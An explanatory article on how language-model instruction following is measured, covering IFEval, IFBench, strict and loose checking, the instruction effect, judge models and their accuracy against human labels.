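# Measuring how well language models follow instructions

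## What instruction following is and what a test of it must tell apart

Instruction following is a language model's ability to produce output that meets the requirements stated in its prompt. A language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, and the prompt is all the text it receives before it starts a response. Companies that build products on these models depend on this ability because they shape a model's behaviour mostly by writing prompts rather than by retraining it. Researchers measure instruction following with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a rule for scoring the responses.

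An instruction-following score is usually easy to compute but harder to interpret, because a response can satisfy an instruction that had no influence on it, and a failure can have several unrelated causes.

### Prompts, constraints and kinds of model

The request "write a recipe in under 100 words, no commas" contains a task (write a recipe) and two constraints (the word limit and the ban on commas). A constraint is one checkable requirement within an instruction. A response can do the task while breaking both constraints, as a good 300-word recipe full of commas would, or meet both constraints without doing the task, as the response "Hello" would.

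Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced the IFEval benchmark in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They chose 25 types of constraint that a short program can check, including word limits and comma bans. They contrast these with instructions such as "write with a funny tone", where two careful readers may disagree about whether a response complies.

In a product, the user often writes only part of the prompt. The system prompt, which the deployer places before the user's messages, holds standing instructions such as "answer only questions about cooking".

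Three kinds of model come up often in this literature. A base model has learned only to continue text, so it may answer the recipe request with four more requests, as if it were continuing a list. An instruction-tuned model has had further training on requests paired with suitable responses. A reasoning model writes out its working before its final answer, and testers normally score only the answer.

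### What the definition leaves out

The definition is narrow on purpose. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, asked what an AI system ought to be aligned with, and he separated goals that people tend to run together. The system could do what a person instructs it to do, or what the person intends, or what the person's behaviour reveals that they prefer. (His list continues with informed preferences, interests and values.)

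The recipe shows how much an instruction, the intention behind it and the person's revealed preference can differ. "Toast the bread. Butter it. Eat." follows the instruction perfectly, but the person probably intended to get something to cook for dinner. If they have opened only dessert recipes for a month, their revealed preference is for dessert, which they did not ask for.

Gabriel regards literal obedience as a poor final goal, citing King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. He also points out that intentions can be misinformed or harmful, and that people reveal preferences for things that hurt them. A high score for instruction following therefore doesn't prove that a system serves its user well, though none of these points counts against measuring it. The practical advantage of the narrow notion is that evaluators can check the response against a text. They still have to do some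 interpretation, such as deciding whether the recipe's title counts towards the 100 words.

Guessing at unstated requirements is a separate skill, and a model can be much worse at it. *SynthDCB* (2026), a benchmark in which models operate devices for a user, tested nine models on the same tasks in eight styles of wording. Average results were best with direct wording and far worse with an "implicit" style that deliberately left out details. The implicit style lowered the success rate of OpenAI's Astra model by 36.3 percentage points against the standard template, from roughly 81% to 45%. Astra's accuracy on individual device settings fell by only 22.8 points, so it still got parts of the job right. Counting the lower success rate as a failure of instruction following would be a mistake, since nobody had stated the missing details.

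A test of instruction following also needs to separate it from knowledge of the subject. *SciMIF* (2026) sorts answers to scientific questions by whether they are correct and whether they meet the constraints. For every model, fewer than 30% of answers were correct and met the constraints. About 20% were correct but broke a constraint, and for several models more than 30% met the constraints but were wrong. A single combined score would not distinguish these two kinds of failure. One way around this problem is to add behavioural instructions to tasks that a reference model can already solve, as *MultiVerse* (2026) does in its benchmark for models that use software tools. In the multi-turn part of that benchmark, however, annotators kept adding instructions until the reference model failed, so its failure rate there partly reflects how they picked the prompts.

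The more helpful response may follow an instruction or break it. If a safe recipe for home-canned beans needs 140 words and the user sets a lower limit, the more helpful response may well be the one that exceeds the limit. That response fails a test of instruction following but might pass a test of helpfulness.

### Three reasons for a failure

If the model writes the recipe with 130 words and four commas, at least three different things may have gone wrong, and the remedy depends on which.

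**The model did not understand the instruction.** If someone asks for the recipe "in the imperative" and gets "you should be chopping the onions", the model may not understand the word "imperative". A tester can check comprehension separately from writing by showing the model two recipes, only one of which follows the instruction, and asking which one does. If the model cannot choose correctly, misunderstanding is the likely cause.

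In *Find the Intention of Instruction*, Moon, Seo and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark on this principle. The model sees a text and must identify the instruction that would have led to it from among distracting instruction-like statements. They concluded that even the newest models of the time fell short. Some of the errors may come from the distracting statements rather than from a failure to understand.

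**The model understood the instruction but could not carry it out.** A model asked for exactly 100 words may restate the rule correctly but write 104 words, then 97 on the next attempt. Near misses in both directions and success on an easier version, such as exactly ten words, point to an execution problem.

Reasoning models offer a partial view of this because their reasoning is visible. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran five sizes of the open model Qwen3 on IFEval with the reasoning mode on and off, and scored how relevant the reasoning was to each constraint. For constraints that require counting or coordination across the whole answer, relevance had almost no correlation with success (about 0.02). In 39 cases, a model met such a constraint with reasoning off and broke it with reasoning on, and the reasoning in those cases was more relevant to the constraint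 than in any other group. The constraint therefore seems to have been present in the reasoning but not carried into the answer. However, 39 cases are few, and the relevance score is rough because it comes from a model built to rank search results.

Those same cases also show that "could not" is always relative to conditions. With reasoning off, the same model could.

*RoboFollow* (2026) tested separately whether a robot's underlying vision-language model understood the scene and whether the robot's actions matched that understanding. The model often did not understand the scene, and when it did, the robot still acted incorrectly.

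**The model could have complied but did something else.** For example, a user asks for a recipe without commas, and the model writes "salt, pepper and oil". When the user repeats the request, the model removes the commas. The evidence for this kind of failure is that the model meets the same constraint when the competing habit is weaker or the reminder is closer.

A ban on a single word is a clean test because almost any other word complies. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with one obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and told it not to use that word. Rana first measured the word's probability without the ban. The model broke the ban in 5% of samples when that probability was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was 0.8 or more. The rule was equally simple in both groups, so the model's tendency to give the ordinary answer explains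 the gap better than difficulty understanding the rule, at least for this one model.

A test of instruction following must tell refusals apart from failed attempts. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) includes a constraint to avoid a given letter and sorts the failures by type. Of GPT-5.2's 493 failures, 443 were refusals in which the model explained that the request was infeasible and used the forbidden letter in the explanation. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had 288 failures, of which one was a refusal and 235 were real attempts that failed. A program that searches for the letter gives all of these the same mark. A refusal also does not prove that the model could have followed the instruction, since testing that requires getting it to try.

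### The instruction effect

All of this concerns failures. Successes need a check too, because a model may do what an instruction demands for reasons that have nothing to do with the instruction. The quantity that deals with this is the instruction effect:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{with the instruction}) - P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{without it})$$

Both rates must come from the same model, on the same tasks and with the same settings, so that the instruction is the only difference.

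Suppose a deployer adds "be polite" to a system prompt, and 95% of responses are polite, compared with 93% without the line. The instruction effect is 2 percentage points. With 200 responses in each condition, the standard error of that difference is about 2.4 points, so the data can't establish that the line has any effect. The line could have raised the rate by at most 7 points, because 93% of responses were already polite without it. Now suppose that "end with a question" gets 60% compliance, compared with 5% without the instruction. The compliance rate is much lower than for politeness, but the effect is 55 points. The second result is much stronger evidence that text can control this model.

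Rana's experiment contains a real case of the same reversal, in which banning a word changed the model's behavior more where compliance was lower. When the forbidden word was unlikely, the model complied 95% of the time, but it would have avoided the word in more than 80% of answers without the ban, so the ban added at most about 15 points. When the word was likely, the model complied only 56% of the time, but the ban cut the word's frequency from at least 80% to 44%, a drop of at least 36 points.

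The effect can also be negative. For the 62 prompts where the word was unlikely without the ban but the model's top-choice answer used it despite the ban, the ban raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average. Part of that increase comes from selecting failures, which require the word to be probable under the ban, but the result still suggests that naming a word can sometimes make the model more likely to use it.

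How much the baseline matters depends on the constraint. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports success on 200 questions with and without the instruction, and also requires that the answer be coherent and adequate. For Qwen3-8B, adding the instruction raised success from 0% to 95% for "no comma" and from 16% to 94% for ending on a question. Long answers rarely lack commas by chance, so for such constraints the plain compliance rate is nearly the whole effect.

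Constraints that describe ordinary good writing are different, because a competent model would probably meet them unasked. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), every model scored close to 1.0 on "avoid contradictions", "clear purpose" and "use unambiguous language". The researchers take this as a sign that current models are well aligned with the principles of clear communication, which may be true. But the scores are weak evidence of instruction following without a comparison to how often the models meet each constraint when it is left out of the same prompts. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) describes a control of this kind. One of its four experiments removes the instruction from multiple-choice questions to see whether models can infer the task from the question and options alone.

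### An old warning about misleading prompts

Deleting the instruction is not always a sufficient control, because any added text may change a model's behaviour, whatever the text means. The best-known demonstration is *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021).

The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences were placed in more than 30 different templates. Some templates gave a proper instruction ("Are we justified in saying that...?"), some a misleading one ("Is this a sports news?"), some an irrelevant remark about boiling bonito flakes, and some added no words at all. The models ranged from 235 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, and in most of the experiments they also received labelled examples to learn from. They learned just as fast with irrelevant templates as with proper instructions.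 Most did about as well with at least one of the two kinds of misleading template.

With no examples in the prompt, T0++, an early instruction-tuned model, reached 78% accuracy when asked whether the second sentence was grammatically correct, the same as with a proper instruction. If it had judged grammar, it would have scored 52.7%, so its good score shows that it did not follow the instruction it was given.

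Webson and Pavlick rejected the idea that the models simply ignored their prompts, because the templates with no added words did far worse than the rest. A proper instruction looked very useful compared with no text but useless compared with a remark about fish flakes, so a careful test includes both comparisons. However, T0++ without examples did distinguish between all the categories of template on average, which hinted that more instruction tuning might help.

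No one seems to have published a direct rerun of these templates on recent models. The closest follow-up is *Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026), which tested four models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters and found prompts that raised accuracy despite having no apparent connection to the task. On Qwen3.5-27B, such prompts averaged 73% over seven benchmarks, against 68% for prompts that an automatic method had optimised for each task. But the researchers found these prompts by generating dozens of candidates and keeping the best scorers on labelled data, and the prompts still told the model to answer the user's question. This shows that some unrelated prompts work very well. Webson and Pavlick's finding was stronger, because their unrelated prompts were written without any search and still worked about as well as real instructions.

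There is also evidence that an instruction's meaning now matters a good deal, at least when obeying it goes against the model's usual behaviour. Batorski and colleagues told models to answer arithmetic problems with a prime number regardless of the question. Qwen3.5-27B did so 66% of the time, against 15% with the best unrelated prompt that the search had found for that purpose. For the 0.8-billion-parameter model the figures were 13% and 14%, so the plain command did no better than the unrelated prompt. *Too Big to Fool* (2024) reports a similar pattern for models told to pick a wrong answer. Accuracy fell in all of them, as the instruction required, and within most families it fell further in the larger models, with Gemma as the exception. Tests like these are more informative than the original design in that a model cannot pass them by doing the task it would have guessed anyway.

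## Testing with instructions that a program can check

The cheapest way to score instruction following is to use only constraints that a short program can check. The program returns the same result every time, and the score doesn't depend on the judgment of an annotator or another model. Most tests of this kind follow the design of IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues released in November 2023.

### How IFEval's prompts came about

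The 25 constraint types in IFEval fall into nine groups. Some types require certain keywords, forbid certain words or set how many times a letter must appear. Some set the length in words, sentences or paragraphs. Others prescribe a format (JSON, a title in double angle brackets, an exact number of bullet points), a language, capital letters throughout, or an exact closing phrase. Many types are templates with blanks, so "answer with at least N words" becomes a different constraint for each value of N.

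The obvious way to build a prompt is to take a task such as "write an essay" and append some constraints. Zhou and colleagues saw two problems with that. Randomly chosen constraints can conflict, as when one asks for five paragraphs and another for fewer than 20 words. And if every word limit has the same wording, a high score may only show that a model copes well with that wording. They therefore worked in four steps:

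1. They appended one to three randomly chosen constraints to each base prompt.
2. They gave a language model a few examples of illogical prompts, had it find others, and removed them.
3. They had a language model rephrase the remaining prompts, again with a few examples to go by.
4. They checked and edited every prompt by hand.

This left 541 prompts. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, counted 305 with one constraint, 179 with two and 57 with three, for a total of 834 constraints. One of the three-constraint prompts asks for a summary of the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, in at least 300 words, with no commas and at least three highlighted sections.

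Each prompt comes with a machine-readable record of its constraints, such as "at least" and "300" for a minimum of 300 words. The checking program uses this record rather than the English sentence that the model was given. This is convenient, but the record and the sentence can disagree.

### Strict and loose checking

The strict check runs the program on the response (for a reasoning model, the final answer only) exactly as the model wrote it.

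Strict checking produces some false negatives. Suppose the prompt asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model ends it with those words but puts "I do like the cake" in bold. Most readers would say the model complied, but bold type appears in the raw text as two asterisks on either side of the words, so a program that searches for the exact phrase doesn't find it.

The loose check tries several edited versions of the response and accepts it if any version passes. There are three edits: deleting the asterisks that mark bold or italic type, deleting the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is:") and deleting the last line (often "Hope it helps."). The program can apply or skip each one, which gives $2^3 = 8$ versions, including the unedited response. For a response $r$ and a constraint $c$,

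$$\text{loose}(r, c) = \max_{t = 1, \dots, 8} \text{strict}(T_t(r), c)$$

where $T_t$ is one of the eight combinations of edits, and strict equals 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

The loose score can never be lower than the strict one, because the unedited response is among the eight versions. But loose checking produces false positives. For example, a model asked for a recipe of at most 100 words might write a 12-word first line and then 95 words of instructions. The response breaks the limit with 107 words, but it passes when the program deletes the first line and counts the remaining 95. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues recommend using the loose score to complement the strict score rather than replace it.

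### From verdicts to a score

Suppose prompt A has three constraints and the response meets two of them, while prompt B has one constraint and the response meets it. The model has met three of the four constraints, so the constraint-level pass rate, which IFEval calls instruction-level accuracy, is 75%. Only the response to prompt B meets every constraint in its prompt, so the prompt-level pass rate is 50%.

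Since each rate has a strict and a loose version, IFEval gives four scores. Zhou and colleagues reported all four for GPT-4 and for PaLM 2 S, a small model from Google, using responses from the second half of 2023:

| Pass rate (%) | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 S |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level, strict | 76.9 | 43.1 |
| Prompt-level, loose | 79.3 | 47.0 |
| Constraint-level, strict | 83.6 | 55.8 |
| Constraint-level, loose | 85.4 | 59.1 |

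Loose checking adds 2 to 4 points to a model's score. Scoring each constraint separately, instead of each prompt as a whole, adds more: about 7 points for GPT-4 and 13 for PaLM 2 S under strict checking.

Most of that larger difference is arithmetic. If a model met every constraint with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, its expected prompt-level rate on IFEval would be

$$\frac{305p + 179p^2 + 57p^3}{541}$$

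For GPT-4's constraint-level rate of 0.836, the formula gives a prompt-level rate of 76.4%, and the actual rate was 76.9%. For PaLM 2 S, it gives 43.5%, and the actual rate was 43.1%. So for these two models, the prompt-level rate adds almost no information to the constraint-level rate. It mainly lowers the score by an amount that depends on how many constraints the test's makers put into each prompt. If every prompt had five constraints as easy as the current ones, GPT-4 would score about 41%, even though it would be just as good at following instructions.

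This makes it risky to compare IFEval scores from different sources. Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, the UK AI Security Institute's implementation of the benchmark, reports the average of all four rates as its final score. That average would be 81.3% for GPT-4, but an accurate report of the same responses could give a score anywhere from 76.9% to 85.4%. The implementation also calculates the standard error of the constraint-level rate by treating the constraints in each prompt as a cluster, because they apply to the same response and may fail together.

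### When the program is wrong

A program's verdicts can be consistent but still wrong. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) list 49 flawed IFEval prompts that they revised, about 9% of the benchmark. They found flawed prompts through manual review and feedback from other users.

Most of these flaws are mild. In 29 cases the prompt asks for only capital or only lower-case letters, while the program also requires English, which the prompt never mentions. This affects a model only if it answers in another language. Eleven prompts have worse flaws, and five of these contradict their own records. For example, one asks for the letter "o" at least six times, but the program accepts the response only if the letter appears fewer than six times, so a model can pass only by disobeying. The other six are impossible to follow, such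 as a prompt that tells the model to repeat a request word for word, commas included, and to use no commas. Dong and colleagues also found a bug in the program that counts letters. It could handle only a to z, so it couldn't check a prompt that asks for at least four "#" symbols.

Eleven bad prompts out of 541 matter much more for models with high scores than they did for GPT-4, which failed 23% of the prompts. Dong and colleagues measured GPT-5 at 95.9%, or about 22 failures. Eleven failures that a model couldn't avoid by following the instructions would be half of that total, so a difference of one or two points between two such models on the original prompts is very weak evidence about either.

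The remedy is to compare the program's verdicts with human ones before using them. *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, a 2026 benchmark with up to 20 instructions in a prompt, includes such an audit, with labels from people who had not seen the program's verdicts. It reports one bug that would be hard to foresee. When a response opened with the marker for a code block, the program mistook that line for a short title. After a correction, 18 of the 19 audited checkers agreed with every human label. The other, which looks for at least two named sources, wrongly rejected three of 15 responses. The audit is small, with 15 to 31 labels per checker. A checker that agrees with all of 15 labels could still have a true error rate as high as 18% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

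### IFBench and the gap it exposed

By 2025 IFEval no longer separated models well. Many leading models, including some with only 2 billion parameters, scored above 80%, higher than the 2023 version of GPT-4. One explanation was that models had improved. Another was overfitting, meaning that training had made them good at IFEval's 25 constraint types but not equally good at constraints in general.

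Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) wrote 52 constraints outside IFEval's list to distinguish the general ability from overfitting. They described this work in *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on their open model of that name. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) then introduced IFBench, which has 58 new constraint types and 300 prompts.

They collected some of the constraints by asking users of language models what they had tried, wrote the rest by hand, and kept those that a Python function could check. The constraints cover counting, ratios, words, sentences, formats and copying, along with some complete tasks such as listing the countries of Africa in reverse alphabetical order. Examples are:

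- keep a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions
- begin each sentence with the last word of the sentence before
- include at least ten palindromes of five or more letters
- put an emoji at the end of every sentence.

Apart from the complete tasks, each constraint is paired with a request from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Pyatkin and colleagues used only requests held back from the public release, so that models could not have trained on them. Human annotators checked that each constraint suited its request.

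IFBench has two settings. In the single-turn setting, the model receives the task and its constraints together. In the rewrite setting, the conversation already contains an answer to the task, and the user asks for a new version that meets a constraint. The two settings can give quite different results, so an IFBench score is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that scored 45.9% in the single-turn setting and 71.7% in the rewrite setting. Another model, which they trained from the corresponding base model, scored 55.8% and 50.0%.

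The main result was that models scored much lower on IFBench than on IFEval. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models at the time, scored below 50% on IFBench. The 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. That gap is far too large to be noise, since *ComplexIF* (2026) puts the 95% confidence interval for a score near 45% on 300 prompts at about ±5.6 points. Many of the differences between individual models are within that margin, though. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models "strongly overfit" to IFEval's constraints.

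### Were the models overfitted, or are the constraints harder?

The gap alone can't establish overfitting, because the two benchmarks differ in more than how familiar models are with them. Pyatkin and colleagues chose constraints for IFBench that were meant to be challenging and attached them to real users' requests, whereas IFEval's requests are synthetic. The number of constraints per prompt doesn't explain the gap, because Wei and colleagues counted an average of 1.15 in IFBench and 1.54 in IFEval, and fewer constraints should make prompt-level scores higher.

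There is good evidence that difficulty explains a large part of the gap. Even within IFEval, where developers have had the same chance to train on every constraint type, some types are much harder than others. Dong and colleagues broke down the accuracy of six strong models by constraint type. The average was 99% for adding a title, 83% for starting a particular paragraph with a given word and 74% for using a letter a given number of times. Counting and exact placement are evidently hard for these models even when the constraint is familiar, and many of IFBench's constraints require one or the other.

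The scores within IFBench vary even more. A slightly earlier version of Tulu 3, which Pyatkin and colleagues used as a starting point for their training experiments, met 45% of the counting constraints, 35% of the format constraints, 13% of the sentence constraints and 7% of the word constraints. Difficulty predicts this spread at least roughly, while novelty alone doesn't, since all of these constraints were new to the model. The word constraints include the ten palindromes and a requirement to use only words whose lengths are prime numbers, which many people would also fail to meet.

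The case for overfitting rests on other evidence. Developers have trained on IFEval's constraint types. Pyatkin and colleagues cite the technical report on Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, which describes making training data by combining synthetic instructions with constraints from IFEval's list. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, 2026) points out that a training set for Tulu 3 has the same structure as IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues also varied how many of IFEval's 25 constraint types went into training. The IFEval score was highest when all 25 were included, while the IFBench score depended much less on the number.

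Comparing similar constraints across the two benchmarks gives mixed evidence on whether difficulty or lack of practice explains the lower scores on IFBench. The same version of Tulu 3 met 69% of IFEval's length constraints and 45% of IFBench's counting constraints, a gap of 24 points, compared with 56 overall. That favours difficulty as the explanation. For format constraints, however, it met 94% on IFEval and 35% on IFBench. Some of IFBench's formats are hard, such as brackets nested five levels deep, but others look no harder than IFEval's, such as a list with a prescribed separator instead of bullet points. If a model can follow "use exactly four bullet points" but can't use the prescribed separator, lack of practice is a natural explanation.

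Later results also suggest that practice matters. In May 2026 Ai2 (2026) reported a top IFBench score of 82.9%, so a model can meet most of the constraints. Scores clustered by developer and did not follow the models' ranking on a broad index of ability, although generally stronger models should do better if the constraints are simply hard. Different training priorities would produce that pattern. But IFBench and 29 constraints for training had been public for about a year by then, and some developers may have practised for it as others had for IFEval.

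Both explanations are probably true. Training on IFEval's types of constraint raised IFEval scores beyond what the models could do with other constraints, but the gap between the two benchmarks doesn't measure by how much. A cleaner test would use models from before November 2023, which can't have trained on IFEval. Their gap would show how much harder IFBench is, and any increase in the gap for later models would be a better estimate of overfitting. A tester who can't do this could write new constraints that are plainly easy. If a model meets familiar constraints but fails these, difficulty is a poor explanation for the failure.

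Harder constraints also make the checker less reliable. A program can count commas exactly, but IFBench includes constraints on syllables, verbs and people's names, for which a program has to rely on word lists or statistical guesses. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for mislabelled items in seven benchmarks. They collected answers from 114 models and found items where stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to disagree with the official answer. The benchmarks tested other abilities, but some items used IFBench's constraints. The errors included responses that passed a check for palindromes or for the position of a keyword but did not comply.

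### What the checkers leave out

Some constraints that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or using only words of prime-number length, are probably rare in real requests. Pyatkin and colleagues concede that their constraints can seem contrived, and that many constraints in real use are hard to check. Ai2 presents IFBench as close to real use because its prompts come from real conversations. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which describes how a company built a model for its own internal requests, calls the prompts of both IFEval and IFBench synthetic and unrepresentative of the requests that deployed systems receive. The two descriptions are compatible, since the tasks in IFBench come from users but researchers added most of the constraints.

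The company instead started from its own traffic. For each sampled request, a language model extracted the constraints that the user had stated and wrote a program to check each one. Automatic tests then filtered out unreliable programs. About a third of the requests remained, which gave 1,000 prompts with roughly 1,800 programs. These prompts lean towards structured output, such as JSON with certain required fields and permitted values. The benchmark is probably a better guide for that company than IFEval, though it leaves out two thirds of the sampled requests.

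Both public benchmarks are also largely limited to English. *M-IFEval*, by Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues, extends IFEval to French, Japanese and Spanish and adds constraints specific to each language.

A more basic limitation is that the programs check only the constraints, not whether the response does the task. One example in the IFEval paper asks who built the first artificial ice rink, tells the model to include the name, location and year, and sets a limit of 487 words. The program checks only the word count, so a short response that doesn't answer the question would pass. The limit is also a poor test because almost any answer to such a question would be under 487 words without the instruction, so the instruction effect is close to zero.

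To measure what a model could score without doing any task, Zhou and Shbita tested a dummy model that answers every prompt with "AAA". It got 17.55 on IFEval. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, scores 19.72 on a public leaderboard. The dummy earned its points mainly on formatting constraints such as length and letter frequency. That string has no commas, stays under any reasonable word limit and avoids nearly every forbidden word. A low IFEval score, even one well above zero, may therefore reflect no instruction following. Benchmark developers can run the same dummy on their own tests in a few seconds, then remove or discount the constraints it passes.

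Strong models seldom write "AAA", but they face a milder version of the problem when a constraint interferes with the task. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. The checker would pass a strange recipe that follows this rule and fail a usable one that repeats "the". They removed outright conflicts from IFBench by hand, but the programs still don't measure whether a compliant recipe is any good. This matters more when developers use the same programs as a training signal, since a model can then learn to satisfy the checker by writing worse answers.

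One way to fix this is to score the content too. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) asks the model to write a document from an outline and attaches constraints to individual sections. For an article on the Ice Hockey World Championships, the history section has to be in German, contain the word "tournament" at least three times, and explain how the championships began. Following the outline counts for 10% of the score and all the other constraints for 90%, so a response with perfect formatting and no real content scores near zero. No short program can decide whether a paragraph explains how a championship began, so *LIFT* uses a judge model for that part. The judge's verdicts reached an F1 score of 0.73 against those of human annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement.

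## Testing with instructions that need a judge

Many requirements in real prompts concern meaning, such as a tone to keep, a persona to play, an audience to write for, or a scope to stay within. No short program can decide whether a recipe suits someone who has never cooked. Testers usually turn each requirement into a yes-or-no question and have another language model, the judge model, answer it. The score then reflects the judge's errors as well as those of the model under test, so testers also have to find out how accurate the judge is.

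### From a request to a score

Suppose the prompt asks for a lentil soup recipe for someone who has never cooked, in the voice of a patient grandmother, using only equipment that a student kitchen would have. Scoring a response takes four steps:

1. Break the request into a rubric, which is a list of yes-or-no criteria. Is the response a recipe for lentil soup? Does it explain every cooking term that a beginner might not know? Does it keep the grandmother's voice to the end? Would a student kitchen have all the equipment?
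2. Have a person write the rubric, or check one that a model has drafted.
3. Show the judge the conversation, the response and the rubric, and ask for a verdict on every criterion.
4. Combine the verdicts into a constraint-level or prompt-level pass rate, counting each criterion as one constraint.

The wording of the criteria matters a lot. "Is the tone right?" leaves the judge to decide what counts as right, and "Is it warm and brief?" has no clear answer for a response that is warm but long. The rubric also has to match the prompt. If the rubric includes nutritional information, which the user never mentioned, the test partly measures helpfulness. If it leaves out the grandmother persona, a response can drop the persona after one sentence without losing points.

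Two benchmarks from 2024 established the method. InFoBench, by Qin and colleagues, breaks each instruction into yes-or-no questions. FollowBench, by Jiang and colleagues, adds up to five constraints to an instruction, one at a time, so a tester can see where a model starts to fail. The wording of the judge's prompt can matter as much as the choice of judge. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that FollowBench's judge agreed with experts in 88% of cases. Agreement fell by 9 points when the prompt no longer described how the constraints had been added, and it fell to 67% with a prompt that asked about overall quality.

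### AdvancedIF

For *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), writers from Surge, a company that supplies training and test data, wrote 1,645 prompts. The person who wrote each prompt also wrote its rubric, with up to 20 criteria, and other people then reviewed it. The prompts cover three settings: a single request with at least six instructions, a conversation in which earlier instructions still apply, and a conversation under a system prompt. In the longer conversations, the judge scores only the last response.

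In AdvancedIF, He and colleagues show a rubric with seven criteria for a conversation about hiking. The criteria include whether the response recommends five to eight hikes, whether each trail name is in bold, italics and underlined, and whether two trails from the previous answer are replaced with new ones. An annotator found that the trail names were in bold but not in italics or underlined. The response met the other six criteria, but it counts as a failure because AdvancedIF reports the share of responses that meet every criterion.

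The scores below are from the November 2025 preprint (the later conference version revised some of its figures) and are for the models' normal thinking settings:

| Setting | Prompts | Criteria per prompt | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | 402 | 7.4 | 86.9% | 83.4% | 78.5% | 75.9% | 72.1% |
| Multi-turn | 736 | 6.1 | 73.9% | 73.3% | 67.1% | 61.8% | 57.1% |
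| System prompt | 507 | 9.8 | 72.8% | 67.3% | 59.5% | 53.8% | 59.4% |
| Average | | | 77.9% | 74.7% | 68.4% | 63.8% | 62.9% |

Four of the five models score lowest in the system-prompt setting, but that setting also has the longest rubrics. If a model met each criterion independently and with the same probability, GPT-5's scores would imply that it meets about 98% of criteria in single requests, 95% in multi-turn conversations and 97% under system prompts. The order is the same for the other four models. This rough estimate suggests that individual criteria are hardest to meet in multi-turn conversations, and that system-prompt scores are low because each response must meet more criteria.

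The scores also don't estimate how often these models fail ordinary users, because the writers tried each prompt on a model and kept it only if the model's last response broke an instruction.

The judge was o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. To validate it, He and colleagues compared its verdicts with human verdicts on a separate set of labelled responses. It reached an average F1 score of 0.723. F1 is the harmonic mean of two rates: the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right, and the share of true positives that it finds. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored only 0.515 with the same prompt, but 0.728 after training on human verdicts.

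A judge with an F1 score of 0.723 can make many errors, and a single wrong rejection fails a response because every criterion must pass. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of the criteria that a response meets, a perfect response to a prompt with ten criteria passes only 82% of the time. Wrongly accepting criteria raises a model's benchmark score, and the F1 score alone doesn't show which kind of error is more common. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists 85.0% for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 as the highest AdvancedIF score. That can be safely compared with GPT-5's 77.9% only if the same judge graded both models.

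### How good judges are

In early tests, judges had to choose between two responses. LLMBar, by Zeng and colleagues (2024), has 419 instructions, each with two responses, and people labelled which response follows the instruction better. Strong models now do well on it. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *IF-RewardBench* that Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly in 89% of LLMBar's adversarial pairs, which are meant to mislead a judge, while Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly in 44%, which is worse than guessing.

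However, knowing which of two responses is better doesn't establish whether either one complies. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to use LLMBar to judge compliance in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, and found that a preferred response could still break constraints and that the other response could meet them all.

IF-RewardBench tests both abilities. It has 842 instructions with about seven responses each. All the responses to an instruction come from the same model, which limits differences in style. For most instructions, two people checked every response against every constraint and a third settled disagreements. Scripts checked the responses to the remaining instructions. The judge has two tasks: giving a verdict on each constraint in a checklist, and ranking the responses without a checklist. The correct ranking places one response above another only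 if the first meets every constraint the second meets and at least one more.

Wen and colleagues tested 22 judges. The table gives results for some of them with the checklist. The last column is Kendall's correlation between the judge's ranking and the correct one. It is 1 if the two rankings have the same order, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Judge | F1 on met constraints | F1 on broken constraints | Ranking |
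|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.238 |

All the judges score well in the first column, but a high score there means little. The responses met 74.6% of the constraints, so a judge that always answered "yes" would have an F1 score of about 0.85 on met constraints, slightly better than Llama-3.3-70B, and zero on broken ones. The judges differ mainly in how well they find violations, and even the best one finds them less reliably than people do. Newer models may well have narrowed that gap, but a tester should still look at the second column first.

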